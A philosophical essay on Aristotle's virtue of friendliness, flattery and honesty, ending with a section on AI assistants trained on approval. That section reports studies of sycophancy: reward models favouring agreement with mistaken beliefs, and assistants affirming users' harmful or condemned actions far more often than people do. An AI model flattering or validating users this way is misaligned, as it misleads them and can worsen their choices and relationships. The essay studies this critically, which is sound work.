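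The accounts can be combined if each answers a separate question. The friendliness scale is about whether someone goes along with the right things, and the dignity scale is about whose wishes he lets direct him, and how far. The obsequious person of IV.6 has a fault of friendliness, and we need the dignity scale only to explain why. He may, for example, think his own judgement is worthless, or he may trust it completely but believe it is cruel to voice it.

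What would help depends on why someone is obsequious. Aristotle's advice to lean towards the opposite extreme suits the kind architect, who knows that the door won't open and only has to say so. It is less useful to a junior colleague who approves the same drawings because he assumes that anything he has noticed must be unimportant. If he forces himself to object, he will do it apologetically and back down as soon as someone frowns. He needs some experience of being right, and it would help if his colleagues asked for his opinion before giving their own.

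## Does friendliness require honesty?

The architect doesn't mean it when she admires a staircase that will block her neighbour's front door. By the standards of IV.6, though, she goes wrong only because the neighbour will have to live with the staircase. The friendly person in that chapter considers what is noble, what is expedient and how much pleasure or pain will follow. Aristotle never mentions truth there, or says that the friendly person must mean what he says.

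The omission looks deliberate. In II.7 (Standard Ebooks), Aristotle says that one of the three social virtues, truthfulness, is concerned with truth, and the other two, friendliness and wit, with pleasantness. He repeats this division at the end of IV.8. Vaccarezza (2012), in *Aristotele e le virtù sociali, EN IV, 1126b 10-1128b 9*, credits it to ancient commentators and says that it is missing from the *Nicomachean Ethics*, but both passages contain it. A single remark can still fall under two virtues. "This soup is delicious" is true or false, and it also pleases the cook. *Aristotle, civility, frankness* is right that both matter in conversation.

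### What truthfulness covers

In IV.7, the chapter on truthfulness, Aristotle criticises the boaster and the mock-modest man, who misdescribe themselves, rather than people who praise others falsely. He assigns honesty in business agreements to another virtue. Vaccarezza reports the translator C. C. W. Taylor's view that modern honesty is a general attachment to telling the truth, while Aristotle's truthful person tells the truth about himself, without exaggerating or understating his merits. On Taylor's reading, a man who tells a novelist that her dull book is a masterpiece has not failed in truthfulness if he describes himself accurately, for example by saying that he reads about one novel a year.

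Aristotle calls the truthful man *authekastos*, a word that might widen the virtue, though scholars disagree about what it means. In Cleveland State University's *Various Virtues and Vices*, he calls "a thing by its own name", which would include calling a dull book dull. Peters's version, in Standard Ebooks' *The Several Moral Virtues and Vices*, has only "always himself". The rest of the sentence favours the narrower sense, because Aristotle adds that this man admits to having what he has, neither more nor less.

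Aristotle describes truthfulness as honesty about oneself, but his reason for valuing it applies much more widely. He says that falsehood is bad in itself and truth noble in itself. He adds that a man who tells the truth when nothing depends on it will tell it even more reliably when something does. According to Vaccarezza, the commentators Gauthier and Jolif conclude that Aristotle bases the duty of sincerity on the beauty of truth rather than its usefulness to society. If they are right, a lie about someone else's book seems no better than a lie about one's own.

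Friendliness is indirectly connected with honesty. The friendly person refuses to give pleasure when that would not be noble. If every falsehood is base, a false compliment is never noble, so he must refuse to give one, even though IV.6 contains no rule about truth. Aristotle also argues in Book VI that practical wisdom brings all the virtues with it, so a fully friendly person would be truthful too. But neither argument settles whether a false compliment is always base or whether truthfulness extends to compliments.

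Aristotle is also more relaxed about falsehood than his principle suggests. His truthful man leans towards understatement, because exaggeration is offensive. Aristotle finds moderate mock modesty refined, and gives Socrates as an example of someone who disclaims qualities that people admire. He mentions adultery, theft and murder as actions that are always wrong, but not lying, though this is weak evidence because he is only giving examples. An anonymous commentator, whom Vaccarezza follows, thought that the truthful man will sometimes force himself to lie, and that he does nothing wrong because the evil is in the intention. Vaccarezza adds that the lie must hurt nobody and serve a greater good. Aristotle himself says only that people speak according to their character unless they have some further end, which describes how people behave but doesn't give them permission to lie.

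Vaccarezza thinks that the friendly person can't lie to his fellow citizens about what is good. She relies partly on the *Magna Moralia*, where the flatterer says more than is true, and she suggests that truthfulness and friendliness are a pair, the first concerned with sincerity about oneself and the second with sincerity towards others. This pairing is attractive, but it isn't in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. She also argues that the friendly person cares about his fellow citizens and so will want to show them what is really good for them. That rules out lies that would mislead someone about how to live, but not telling a host that his dry cake was lovely.

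Aquinas extended truthfulness to cover such remarks. Pinsent (2013), in *The Non-Aristotelian Virtue of Truth from the Second-Person Perspective*, points out that Aristotle opposes two vices to truthfulness and that Aquinas adds two more, lying and hypocrisy. Pinsent is replying to Kevin Flannery, who thinks Aquinas is still describing Aristotle's virtue, partly because both start from the principle that falsehood is bad in itself. Pinsent thinks it is a different virtue, because one grave sin can destroy it, whereas a single action can't destroy a habit. They agree that Aquinas went well beyond IV.7. According to Brower, in *Aquinas on the Nature of Lying*, Aquinas prohibits lying absolutely and counts any assertion of a falsehood as a lie, even if the speaker doesn't intend to deceive. On that view the guest may not praise the cake, even if the host knows it is dry.

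### Other reasons against false praise

IV.6 already condemns false praise that leads someone into injury or disgrace. This covers most of the serious cases, but it makes the wrongness of the praise depend on its consequences. If the architect's neighbour runs out of money and never builds the staircase, her "How lovely" turns out harmless.

In IV.3 Aristotle gives a reason for honesty that doesn't depend on results. The great-souled man is open about whom he loves and hates, because it is cowardly to hide one's feelings and "care less for truth than for what people will think". The charge of cowardice fits a man who praises his brother-in-law's new kitchen because he dreads an awkward silence, but it doesn't fit everyone who gives false praise. A courtier who lies to a tyrant about a lost battle may be risking his life, and a nurse who admires a dying patient's drawings has nothing to fear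 from him. The great-souled man is also rare, and even he speaks ironically to ordinary people. But cowardice is a fault in anyone, so Aristotle's reason doesn't apply only to the great-souled.

Plato, Aristotle's teacher, objected to flattery on other grounds. In his *Gorgias*, which Perseus provides in English, Socrates argues that rhetoric is a branch of flattery. He lists four arts that care for the body or the soul and pairs each with an imitation: gymnastics with self-adornment, medicine with cookery, legislation with sophistry, and justice with rhetoric. The imitations offer whatever is most pleasant at the moment. Socrates says that if a cook and a doctor competed before boys over who understood good and bad food, the doctor would starve to death. He calls flattery a disgrace because "it aims at the pleasant and ignores the best". He also denies that flattery is an art, since the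 flatterer has a knack for pleasing people but can't explain the nature of what he gives them.

The cook pretends to know which foods are best for the boys, even if everything he says about his pastries, such as how sweet they are, is true. This pretence is why Eylon and Heyd find a disregard of truth in Plato's account as well as an effort to please. But Socrates's main complaint is that the cook ignores what is good for the boys. That complaint doesn't apply to the friendly person of IV.6, who considers what is expedient before he gives pleasure. It also wouldn't apply to someone who told a kind lie after thinking carefully about the other person's good.

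Aristotle makes a similar contrast in X.3. He says that a friend seems to keep us company for the sake of the good and a flatterer for the sake of pleasure, and that people praise the friend and blame the flatterer. He takes this as evidence that pleasure is not the good, or else that pleasures differ in kind. Eylon and Heyd cite the passage to show that Aristotle bases the distinction on truth and pleasure, but he mentions the good there, not truth. A friend can say something false for someone's good. For example, if a climber loses his nerve halfway up a cliff, his friend may tell him that he is doing well when he isn't.

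### Flattery that is true

Flatterers can also tell the truth. Eylon and Heyd argue that a true compliment is flattery if the speaker would have given a false one had it been more useful. Unlike the coins in a bribe, which keep their value, they say a compliment loses its value as a compliment when it is given to win favour. Drawing on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's rule that one should assert only what one knows, they suggest a similar rule for compliments. The flatterer may be an excellent judge and happen to be right, but he would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, so his saying it is no evidence.

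The setting can also turn true praise into flattery. Eylon and Heyd give the example of listing someone's degrees and awards, which is appropriate when introducing her at a public lecture but not at a private dinner.

Their argument about evidence also applies to obsequious people, who would have praised bad work too. In small matters, it even applies to the friendly person, who prefers to please and may say "What a nice evening" after an ordinary one. This does little harm, because hosts know that guests say such things. Eylon and Heyd accept that a knowingly false compliment may be tactful or polite rather than flattering, so on their account falsehood is neither necessary nor sufficient for flattery.

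A flatterer whose praise is true may still be lying about himself, if he is only pretending to be a friend. This comes close to the boasting Aristotle describes in IV.7, where people who boast for money claim qualities that benefit others and whose absence is easy to hide, such as medical skill. Devotion also fits that description, though Aristotle doesn't make the connection. Someone who is merely obsequious need not pretend to any special devotion, so he may not be dishonest in this way.

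Aristotle also makes quarrelsomeness, not bluntness, the opposite vice, which suggests that he isn't measuring friendliness by truthfulness. A blunt man and a quarrelsome man may both criticize a bad drawing, but the blunt man will admit when a drawing is good, while the quarrelsome man will still find something to complain about.

### The bad manuscript

Immanuel Kant raised a well-known problem of this kind in his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). An author asks a reader, "How do you like my work?", and will take the slightest hesitation as an insult (quoted in Ramsauer 2026, *Kant's Casuistical Questions*). Kant asks whether the reader may say what the author expects, and doesn't answer. A commenter on AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers reply to questions from the public, thinks this is significant, because Kant would have said that one must not mislead the author if he had been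 convinced of it. But Kant added questions like this to each of his discussions of particular duties in that part of the book, and leaving one open doesn't mean he permitted the untruth. He was also asking only about untruths told out of politeness, as the commenter notes, so his question doesn't cover a reader who wants something from the author.

Suppose a land surveyor has written a novel about a flooded valley and lends it to a woman in his choir. The flood scenes are vivid, but the rest is dull and the ending is implausible. When he asks what she thought, she could say nothing, praise the flood scenes, call the whole book wonderful or tell him it is bad. Her best answer depends on what he plans to do next. He may only want to have a few copies bound for his family, or he may be about to leave his job to write two more novels.

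She could avoid lying by saying nothing, but that would insult the author in Kant's example and probably the surveyor too. The surveyor would be hurt without learning what was wrong with the book. Silence is worse if he has just told her he is resigning, because he may take it as agreement.

Praising only the flood is tactful in Eylon and Heyd's sense of leaving things unsaid to spare someone embarrassment. If he wrote the book for his family, this is probably what a friendly person would do. "I could hear the water coming up the stairs" is true and will please him, and he doesn't need to hear about the letter. By Eylon and Heyd's test, the praise is also honest as long as she would not have said it about a dull flood. But if he is about to resign, the same sentence could do him great harm, because he will assume that she liked the rest. IV.6 then requires her to tell him about the rest,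 since a small disappointment now could save him his salary. Friendliness therefore demands more candour here than a rule against lying, which would let her stop at the flood.

For the same reason, calling the whole book wonderful is clearly wrong if the surveyor is about to resign. If the book is for his family, IV.6 gives no clear reason against it. The lie will delight him and do him no harm, and his relatives are unlikely to laugh at him. Unless every falsehood is base, friendliness permits the lie, and only a separate duty of honesty forbids it. The AskPhilosophers comment mentions intermediate answers, such as calling the book "decent" or saying that one "got a lot out of it". Someone who thinks all lies are wrong has to decide whether these answers count as lies. The friendly person cares more about what the surveyor will do after hearing them.

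She still has a practical reason not to say "wonderful". Next year he may show her a second novel and tell her he is about to quit his job. If she praised the first novel without reservation, he will have little reason to believe her doubts about the second. Friendly people sometimes have to warn others, and a warning is useful only if people believe it. They therefore need to be fairly honest even in small matters, though this doesn't mean that every polite lie is wrong.

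It would not be dishonest for her to tell him flatly that the book is bad. But if the book is for his family, saying so would hurt him for no purpose, and by the standard in IV.6 she should not do it. If he is about to resign, she has to object, but she can start with the ending and suggest that he keep his job until a publisher has accepted something. She may have to be blunter if he laughs this off.

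Friendliness alone is least able to explain honesty when her opinion can have no further consequences. If the surveyor is dying and asks only whether the book is good, he will never need her warnings, and nothing he does will depend on her answer. She could still praise the flood, but if he asks about the whole book and she refuses to say more than she believes, her reason must be that falsehood is bad in itself.

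## Is friendliness a virtue or only good manners?

Friendliness alone gives the choir member no reason to avoid a kind lie to a dying author. This makes it look like a pleasant manner that needs other virtues to limit it. Near the end of Book III of the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle says that friendliness and the other means he has just listed are praiseworthy but are not virtues, and that their opposites are not vices.

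### Does the friendly person choose?

His reason is that these states "do not involve purposive choice". Earlier in Book III, while discussing courage, he explains that choice matters because a virtuous person always chooses in order to do what is fine. Many people face danger because they are drunk and hopeful, in love, or angry like wild boars, and they only resemble the brave. A man who chats kindly to everyone in the post office because he has slept well may resemble a friendly person in the same way.

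Aristotle then classes all these means as emotions. He says that because they are natural, they contribute to the natural virtues, which differ from the full virtues in that people can have them without thought. For example, righteous indignation contributes to justice and modesty to temperance, but he doesn't say what friendliness contributes to.

The friendly person of *Nicomachean Ethics* IV.6 seems to exercise the choice that the *Eudemian Ethics* denies him. Aristotle says this person "will choose" to give pain when a pleasure is shameful or harmful, and the Greek verb matches the Eudemian word for choice. The friendly person also decides by reference to the noble, the aim that the *Eudemian Ethics* requires of a virtuous person, so he meets its test for virtue.

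The Eudemian friendly person also uses judgement, since he goes along with whatever pleasures seem best and not with all of them. This counts against reading the treatises as describing different people, one pleasant by temperament and the other by judgement. In *The Virtue of Aristotle's Ethics* (2009), Gottlieb argues that the idea that these means are just emotions "will not hold up". She accepts that envy and shame are emotions, because they are not settled states that make us feel things in particular ways on particular occasions. Someone who forgets a name may feel ashamed for only a minute, whereas a friendly person stays friendly all year. She also describes vices as dispositions that lead to indiscriminate behaviour and virtues as discriminating, and by that standard even the Eudemian friendly person has a virtue. Most likely, Aristotle put a settled state in a list with several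 feelings and then described the whole list as feelings. Gottlieb concludes that there is no reason to leave the nameless virtues off his list of virtues.

Aristotle's claim that the opposite states aren't vices also depends on choice. W. W. Fortenbaugh, in *Die Charaktere Theophrasts*, a German article on Theophrastus's character sketches, gives a reason to doubt the claim when he argues that Aristotle firmly connects virtue with choosing actions for their own sake but is much less clear about vice. We blame the unambitious man because he doesn't want to be honoured even for noble things. He may want leisure instead, or be afraid of competition, but neither motive is part of his vice. The quarrelsome person also lacks something, a concern for other people's pain, so he can have a vice even if he never decided that opposing people was worth doing for its own sake.

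A better objection is that most friendly acts are too quick to be choices. A woman who holds a lift door and smiles at the man running towards it hasn't deliberated about what is noble. But many brave acts are just as quick. In *Nicomachean Ethics* III.8, Aristotle says that a man who stays calm in a sudden alarm shows courage more clearly than one who had time to prepare, because his response comes from his state of character. The woman's smile can also come from a state of character, one she formed by choosing well in the past and that still lets her choose differently when she needs to.

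The *Eudemian Ethics* is therefore right to deny that friendliness is a virtue in people who are only cheerful by nature. Such a person would hold the lift door, but would also smile along while a colleague mocked a trainee's accent, because he is cheerful with everyone. Thought might turn his temperament into a virtue. Grönroos, in a review of *The Virtue of Aristotle's Ethics*, finds this part of Gottlieb's account plausible, although he thinks she fails to show why one virtue should require all the others. The denial doesn't apply to a person who can stop being pleasant when there is good reason to.

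### Can a virtue do without passion?

If virtues of character are good ways of feeling, it is hard to see which feeling the friendly person gets right. Courage concerns fear, and good temper concerns anger. In IV.5 Aristotle says that the good-tempered man is angry at the right things and for the right length of time, so he feels a passion correctly. But in the next chapter he says that friendliness "implies no passion or affection for one's associates".

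According to Vaccarezza, Fortenbaugh's *Aristotle and the Questionable Mean-Dispositions* (1968) treats friendliness, truthfulness and wit as traits of character and not as virtues proper. Fortenbaugh's article on Theophrastus explains how a trait can fall short of a virtue. Theophrastus's talkative man (*lalos*) sometimes seems to want admiration, but he may also just enjoy the sound of his own voice. The sketch works with either motive because it describes a regular pattern of behaviour. By contrast, Aristotle's liberal man has to give for the sake of the noble, so a miser who spends lavishly to gain something isn't liberal.

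In IV.6, Aristotle separates the friendly person from the obsequious person and the flatterer by what they aim at, so he is describing more than a pattern of behavior. A pattern alone would not be a virtue. When a hotel trains its receptionists to smile at every guest, a guest can't tell from the smile whether a receptionist is friendly, obedient or hoping for a tip. On Fortenbaugh's own account of virtue, the friendly person seems to qualify because he chooses to give pleasure for its own sake and declines to when doing so would be shameful, though he would still lack a passion.

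In Greek, however, "without passion" (*aneu pathous*) comes immediately before "and without affection for those he associates with". This rules out love and hatred as the friendly person's reasons, but it doesn't imply that he feels nothing. Aristotle also says that the friendly person is wary of giving pain and finds some things hard to take, which would be odd descriptions of a man without feelings.

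Aristotle may not need a passion with its own name to count friendliness as a virtue. Liberality concerns money, yet in the *Eudemian Ethics* he describes it through feelings. The stingy man is too pleased by every gain and too pained by every expense, the prodigal feels both less than he should, and the liberal man feels both as he should. Friendliness can work similarly. An obsequious person is too pained by other people's displeasure and will say almost anything to relieve it. A quarrelsome person hardly feels it. A friendly person minds it enough to avoid causing it without a reason, but not so much that he can't speak up. Aristotle doesn't give this account himself, but it fits what he says about all three characters.

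It also fits Aristotle's general theory. In the translation of II.8 in *The Complete Aristotle*, he compares middle states with their extremes "both in passions and in actions". A review of *Aristotle and the Virtues* quotes Howard Curzer's definition of each virtue as a disposition to act and feel rightly in its own sort of situation. If Curzer is right, someone who acts perfectly in company but feels nothing has only part of the virtue.

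Aquinas considers a related charge, that showing signs of friendship to people one doesn't love is a pretence. In New Advent's *Question 114. The friendliness which is called affability*, he replies that everyone is naturally everyone's friend "by a certain general love", and that a pleasant word to a stranger expresses this love. The speaker isn't pretending to be a close friend, because we don't treat strangers as intimately as we treat close friends. Two walkers who say good morning to each other deceive nobody, since neither takes the greeting as a sign of close friendship.

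IV.6 doesn't require general love, though Aristotle comes close to the idea in VIII.1, when he remarks that people who travel can see how dear every human being is to every other. The reply is weaker for someone who lacks this love. Suppose a dentist finds all her patients tiresome but always speaks to them kindly and warns them when they need to hear bad news. She isn't a flatterer, and her patients have no complaint. Aristotle would probably compare her to the self-controlled person, who does the right thing against his inclinations and so isn't yet virtuous.

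So the objection refutes the view that a friendly person can be completely indifferent to the people he meets. He doesn't have to be fond of them, but he has to dislike hurting them and take some pleasure in their pleasure.

### Is it too trivial to be a virtue?

Friendliness concerns small matters, such as whether to laugh at a dinner party, and many of its rules are local. Guests in one country take off their shoes at the door, but in another this would embarrass their host. It seems strange to rank a person who gets these things right beside a courageous person who saves a city or dies for his friends.

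Aristotle thought a virtue could concern small things. In IV.4 he describes one that deals with "middling and unimportant objects" in matters of honour. He says it is related to greatness of soul as ordinary generosity is to spending on a grand scale. His argument that excess and deficiency imply a mean works for small things as well as great ones. But it shows only that conduct in small matters can be right or wrong, and a critic might object that a table can also be laid rightly or wrongly.

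Friendliness, unlike table-laying, isn't a matter of following a code. *Aristotle, civility, frankness* warns against confusing this virtue with being "polite". A housing officer who turns down a family's application in a courteous letter, and mentions on the fourth page that they have seven days to appeal, has broken no rule of etiquette, but a friendly person would have put the deadline at the top. A plumber who swears at the boiler, then rings at nine in the evening to make sure nobody has lit it, is friendlier than the officer despite having worse manners.

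These examples matter partly because money and safety are at stake, and justice or kindness already covers those. The housing officer may well have treated the family unjustly, and a person could warn them about the deadline without being good company. But how he warned them would matter too, because if he made them feel stupid for not having read the letter, they might be too ashamed to ask him how to appeal. Friendliness covers the pain a warning causes as well as the reason for giving it, and justice offers little guidance about that pain.

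Vaccarezza asks whether the social virtues are only advice about *bon ton*, or good form. She answers that they are more than this, because fellow citizens choose sociability as an end that corresponds to something in human nature, rather than merely inheriting it as a convention. She also mentions the ancient commentator Aspasius, who observed that a person can exercise the other virtues towards himself, but the three social virtues only in exchanges of words and actions with others.

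Aquinas attaches friendliness to justice because both are directed towards other people. Collins (2009) also notes, in *Political Wit and Enlightenment*, that Aristotle discusses the three social virtues on the way to his account of justice. But in New Advent's text of Aquinas, friendliness falls short of justice in the strict sense, because nobody owes pleasant company as a legal debt or in return for a favour. A man owes it by a "debt of equity", so the people he lives among have a claim to it, although they can't enforce it in court.

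Aquinas supports this claim by comparing joy with truth. Human beings are social animals, and a society in which nobody told the truth would not last. He thinks people also can't live together without joy, and cites Aristotle's remark that nobody can put up with a joyless companion even for a day. He concludes that each person is bound to live agreeably with others, unless there is a reason to sadden them for their own good.

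The argument shows that a society needs a good deal of pleasantness, but it doesn't quite show that each person owes it. A village can survive one surly postman, but he is still at fault because he enjoys everyone's greetings and gives nothing back. If all his neighbours did the same, his own mornings would be much worse. This is a complaint about fairness, which seems to be what "equity" needs to mean here. It also suggests why the debt is small and has exceptions. Nobody would say that the postman owed the village a cheerful face in the week after his wife's funeral. Aquinas says that a wise man goes to a house of mourning to comfort people, not to bring them more sorrow.

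He also answers the suggestion that pleasant company is a matter for temperance, the virtue that restrains pleasure. Temperance curbs the pleasures of the senses, but he thinks the pleasures of fellowship arise from reason, when one person behaves suitably towards another, and don't need the same restraint. A critic who thinks sociability is frivolous may be confusing these two kinds of pleasure.

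Particular customs are trivial, and so are most single failures to observe them. A man who forgets to take off his shoes has not shown a bad character. But a settled habit of caring how one's words affect people matters, because we spend much more of our lives with colleagues, neighbours and shopkeepers than in danger, and they have to live with our habits.

### Should a friendly person take notice of rank?

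Aristotle says the friendly person will associate differently "with people in high station and with ordinary people", giving each what is fitting. This sounds uncomfortably like the conduct he condemns. If a man contradicted his gardener but kept quiet when a minister said the same foolish thing, we would suspect him of wanting to please the minister.

Aristotle's defender can reply that rank affects only how the friendly person objects, as with the clerk who sends the chairman a note about his figures. But this doesn't explain why rank should affect even that, and calling something "fitting" can easily hide a prejudice. Aristotle explains the word in the *Eudemian Ethics* while discussing lavish spending, which must suit the spender, the recipient and the occasion. His example is the Athenian statesman Themistocles. People thought his splendid mission to Olympia didn't suit him because of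 his former low station, but would have suited Cimon, a richer and better-born rival. Aristotle reports this opinion without objecting to it.

The virtue may therefore depend on a social order that few readers would now defend. Vaccarezza calls the social virtues excellences of the citizen, not of the human being as such. Limiting friendliness to fellow citizens in this way makes the problem worse, because Athenian citizens lived among many slaves and resident foreigners, who would then have no share in it. Curzer denies that the social virtues are "anachronistic throwbacks to an aristocratic age" and, according to the review of *Aristotle and the Virtues*, finds them surprisingly modern. Anyone who defends that view has to explain what "fitting" means without the aristocracy.

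Aquinas gives part of an answer. To show that affability is a virtue, he quotes a verse from the book of Sirach, "Make thyself affable to the congregation of the poor". He also considers the objection that Aristotle's friendly person treats everyone alike, while justice forbids treating unequal people equally. He replies that the friendly person treats everyone alike only in the sense of treating each person fittingly. His account extends the virtue to people who have no rank, without abolishing rank. Aquinas leaves out the end of the verse, which in the Douay Bible is an instruction to bow one's head to a great man.

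Aristotle's three considerations are still useful if we change what counts under each. An office can be a reason for special treatment while someone is exercising it. A barrister stands when the judge enters court because this helps everyone take the proceedings seriously. She needn't let him go ahead of her at the supermarket, and if she does so because she has a case before him next week, she is flattering him. Age, grief, deafness and inexperience are also reasons to treat people differently, and none of them depends on birth or wealth.

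Power matters too, but people often need to be gentler with their staff than with their superiors, which is the reverse of deference. Suppose a managing director tells a trainee that his report was thin. The trainee may worry about it all weekend. If the trainee said the same about one of her reports, she might forget it by lunchtime. In IV.6, Aristotle tells the friendly person to compare the pain he causes with the good it will do, so the director has to be more careful with the trainee than he has to be with her.

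Without the old order, "fitting" gives less guidance. Aristotle's first readers knew how to greet a general, and could apply the word without much thought. Grönroos complains that learning that a virtuous person hits the mean for the situation doesn't advance our understanding much, and that there is "an air of circularity" in explaining virtue by how such a person would react. The complaint is stronger when people no longer agree about what each situation requires. The friendly person can still consider what is noble, what is expedient and how much pain is involved, but he has to work out more for himself.

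The objection therefore succeeds against the ranks that Aristotle took for granted, and against anyone who uses "fitting" to excuse them. It doesn't show that a friendly person should treat everyone identically, which would sometimes be unkind. He also can't ignore customs of respect just because they have a bad history, since people notice when others observe them selectively. On some hospital wards the staff call an eighty-four-year-old patient Doris but expect her to call the surgeon Mr Hale. They may intend no insult, and she may like being called Doris. But she may have been Mrs Pritchard to everyone outside her family for sixty years, so a friendly nurse would ask which name she prefers.

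## How do AI assistants trained on approval behave towards the people they talk to?

Aristotle was writing about people, but several of his signs of someone who pleases too much are outward behaviour, so we can look for them in anything that holds a conversation. Such a person praises everything, opposes nothing, avoids causing pain and treats unlike people alike. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now talk with hundreds of millions of people, and studies have measured how much their replies show these signs. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which covers excessive agreement, praise and validation, whatever the motive, if there is one.

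### How approval training works

An assistant trained on approval is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers first train it on a huge amount of text to produce a base model, which can continue a text but isn't yet much use for answering questions. Later they adjust it towards answers that people like, through a procedure usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and raters compare the answers in pairs and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to build a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model.

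Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what it does to agreement. The standard reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a man writes that he is sure the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer agrees with him and the other corrects him. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the formula scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

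The developers then look for the model that maximises

average reward − w × (departure from the original model)

where w is the weight of the penalty, and a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the size of the departure. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/w) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With only two answers, this means that

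new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(lead/w)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the multiplier is e^4.05, or about 58. If the original model was equally likely to agree with the man and to correct him, the new one agrees about 98% of the time, even though the raters only mildly preferred agreement.

| Penalty weight | Agreement after training, if the original model agreed 50% of the time | If it agreed 1% of the time |
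|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 37% |

A model that already corrects a mistake with great confidence is therefore harder to train out of doing so. By the same arithmetic, if 60% of raters had preferred the correction, the evenly balanced model would have ended up correcting the man 98% of the time.

The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that raters' choices fit the formula, that the reward model has learned those choices exactly, and that training finds the best possible solution, which real training only approximates. With many possible answers, a majority for agreement may not be enough. Shapira and colleagues show that a few corrections that raters overwhelmingly prefer can outweigh many narrow wins for agreement.

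They also checked how often publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief than to answers that correct it. They added a mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, then scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they optimised for approval by having a model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, sycophantic agreement rose on those prompts as the number of answers grew, and fell on the others.

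Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since people seldom mark down an answer for agreeing with them.

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from approval training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews the dispute. Some early work found that base models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that approval training made no difference. Other studies, including one from 2026, found that base models rarely yield to users and that later training makes them yield more, while another recent study found that later training mainly makes models yield less. The findings differ partly because researchers measure sycophancy in different ways. *Sycophantic Agreement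 Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models can also learn sycophantic agreement from preference data that seems unrelated to it, so developers may be unable to prevent it just by removing flattering examples. The worked number shows that approval training can produce a sycophantic model, but not that it is the only cause.

### How often assistants take the user's side

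*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on three sets of prompts. The first set contained 3,027 requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of them, readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. A language model then judged whether each reply explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

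On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On the requests for advice, people affirmed the user in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%, a gap of 48 points. According to The Decoder, the gap ranged from 38 points for the least affirming model to 55 for the most. The models also approved of 51% of the forum posters whom readers had condemned and 47% of the harmful acts.

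These rates are high, but an assistant that affirms half of the condemned posters still opposes some of them. The percentages also leave out every reply that neither approved nor disapproved. On the requests for advice, the typical model took a clear position only 885 times out of 3,027. The models resemble someone who often avoids giving a verdict and, when he gives one, usually sides with the person he is talking to.

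The wording of the replies also suggests that the models avoid causing pain. In Stanford (2026), they rarely told users outright that they were right, and usually expressed approval in neutral, rather academic language. One user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called the behaviour "unconventional" and said that it seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. This reply fails by the standard of IV.6, because a plain answer would have caused a small pain, while the lie could end the relationship.

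Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with an affirming or a critical model. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had talked to the critical model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to the affirming one.

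The experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the affirmation and how much from the criticism. One experiment varied the warmth of the replies separately from their content, and warmth had no significant effect on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. An assistant could keep a friendly manner, as Aristotle's friendly person does, and still tell the user to apologise.

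Participants also rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Approval training learns from ratings like these. Developers can't rely on users to notice the problem either, since Stanford reports that participants found the affirming and critical replies equally objective.

### Are people a fair standard of comparison?

Meng's *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* in July 2026, accepts that rewarding user preference predictably produces sycophancy but questions the human baselines. It argues that popular online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people behave in real company, and that people are often sycophantic too (Simanaitis, 2026, quotes the main passages in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). This objection is reasonable, because an anonymous reader can easily tell a stranger that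 he has treated his girlfriend badly, while a colleague who shares his office may say something kinder. The human approval rate on the forum posts is also 0% by design, since the researchers chose posts where the verdict went against the writer. Some individual readers probably took the writer's side.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and her co-authors reply that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an assistant to play, and that users often expect several at once. They chose judges with no stake in the dispute because many people treat assistants as neutral outsiders. They got similar results with paid online workers, and they leave open whether friends and relatives would respond more like the models.

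Assistants affirm people more than disinterested strangers do, but nobody yet knows how far the same is true of friends. The three experiments don't depend on the comparison with humans, because they compare one kind of reply with another. The human average is also the wrong standard for judging the replies. A host's bad poem is still bad if every dinner guest praises it. The readers' votes matter because they are evidence, though imperfect, that the person asking was in the wrong.

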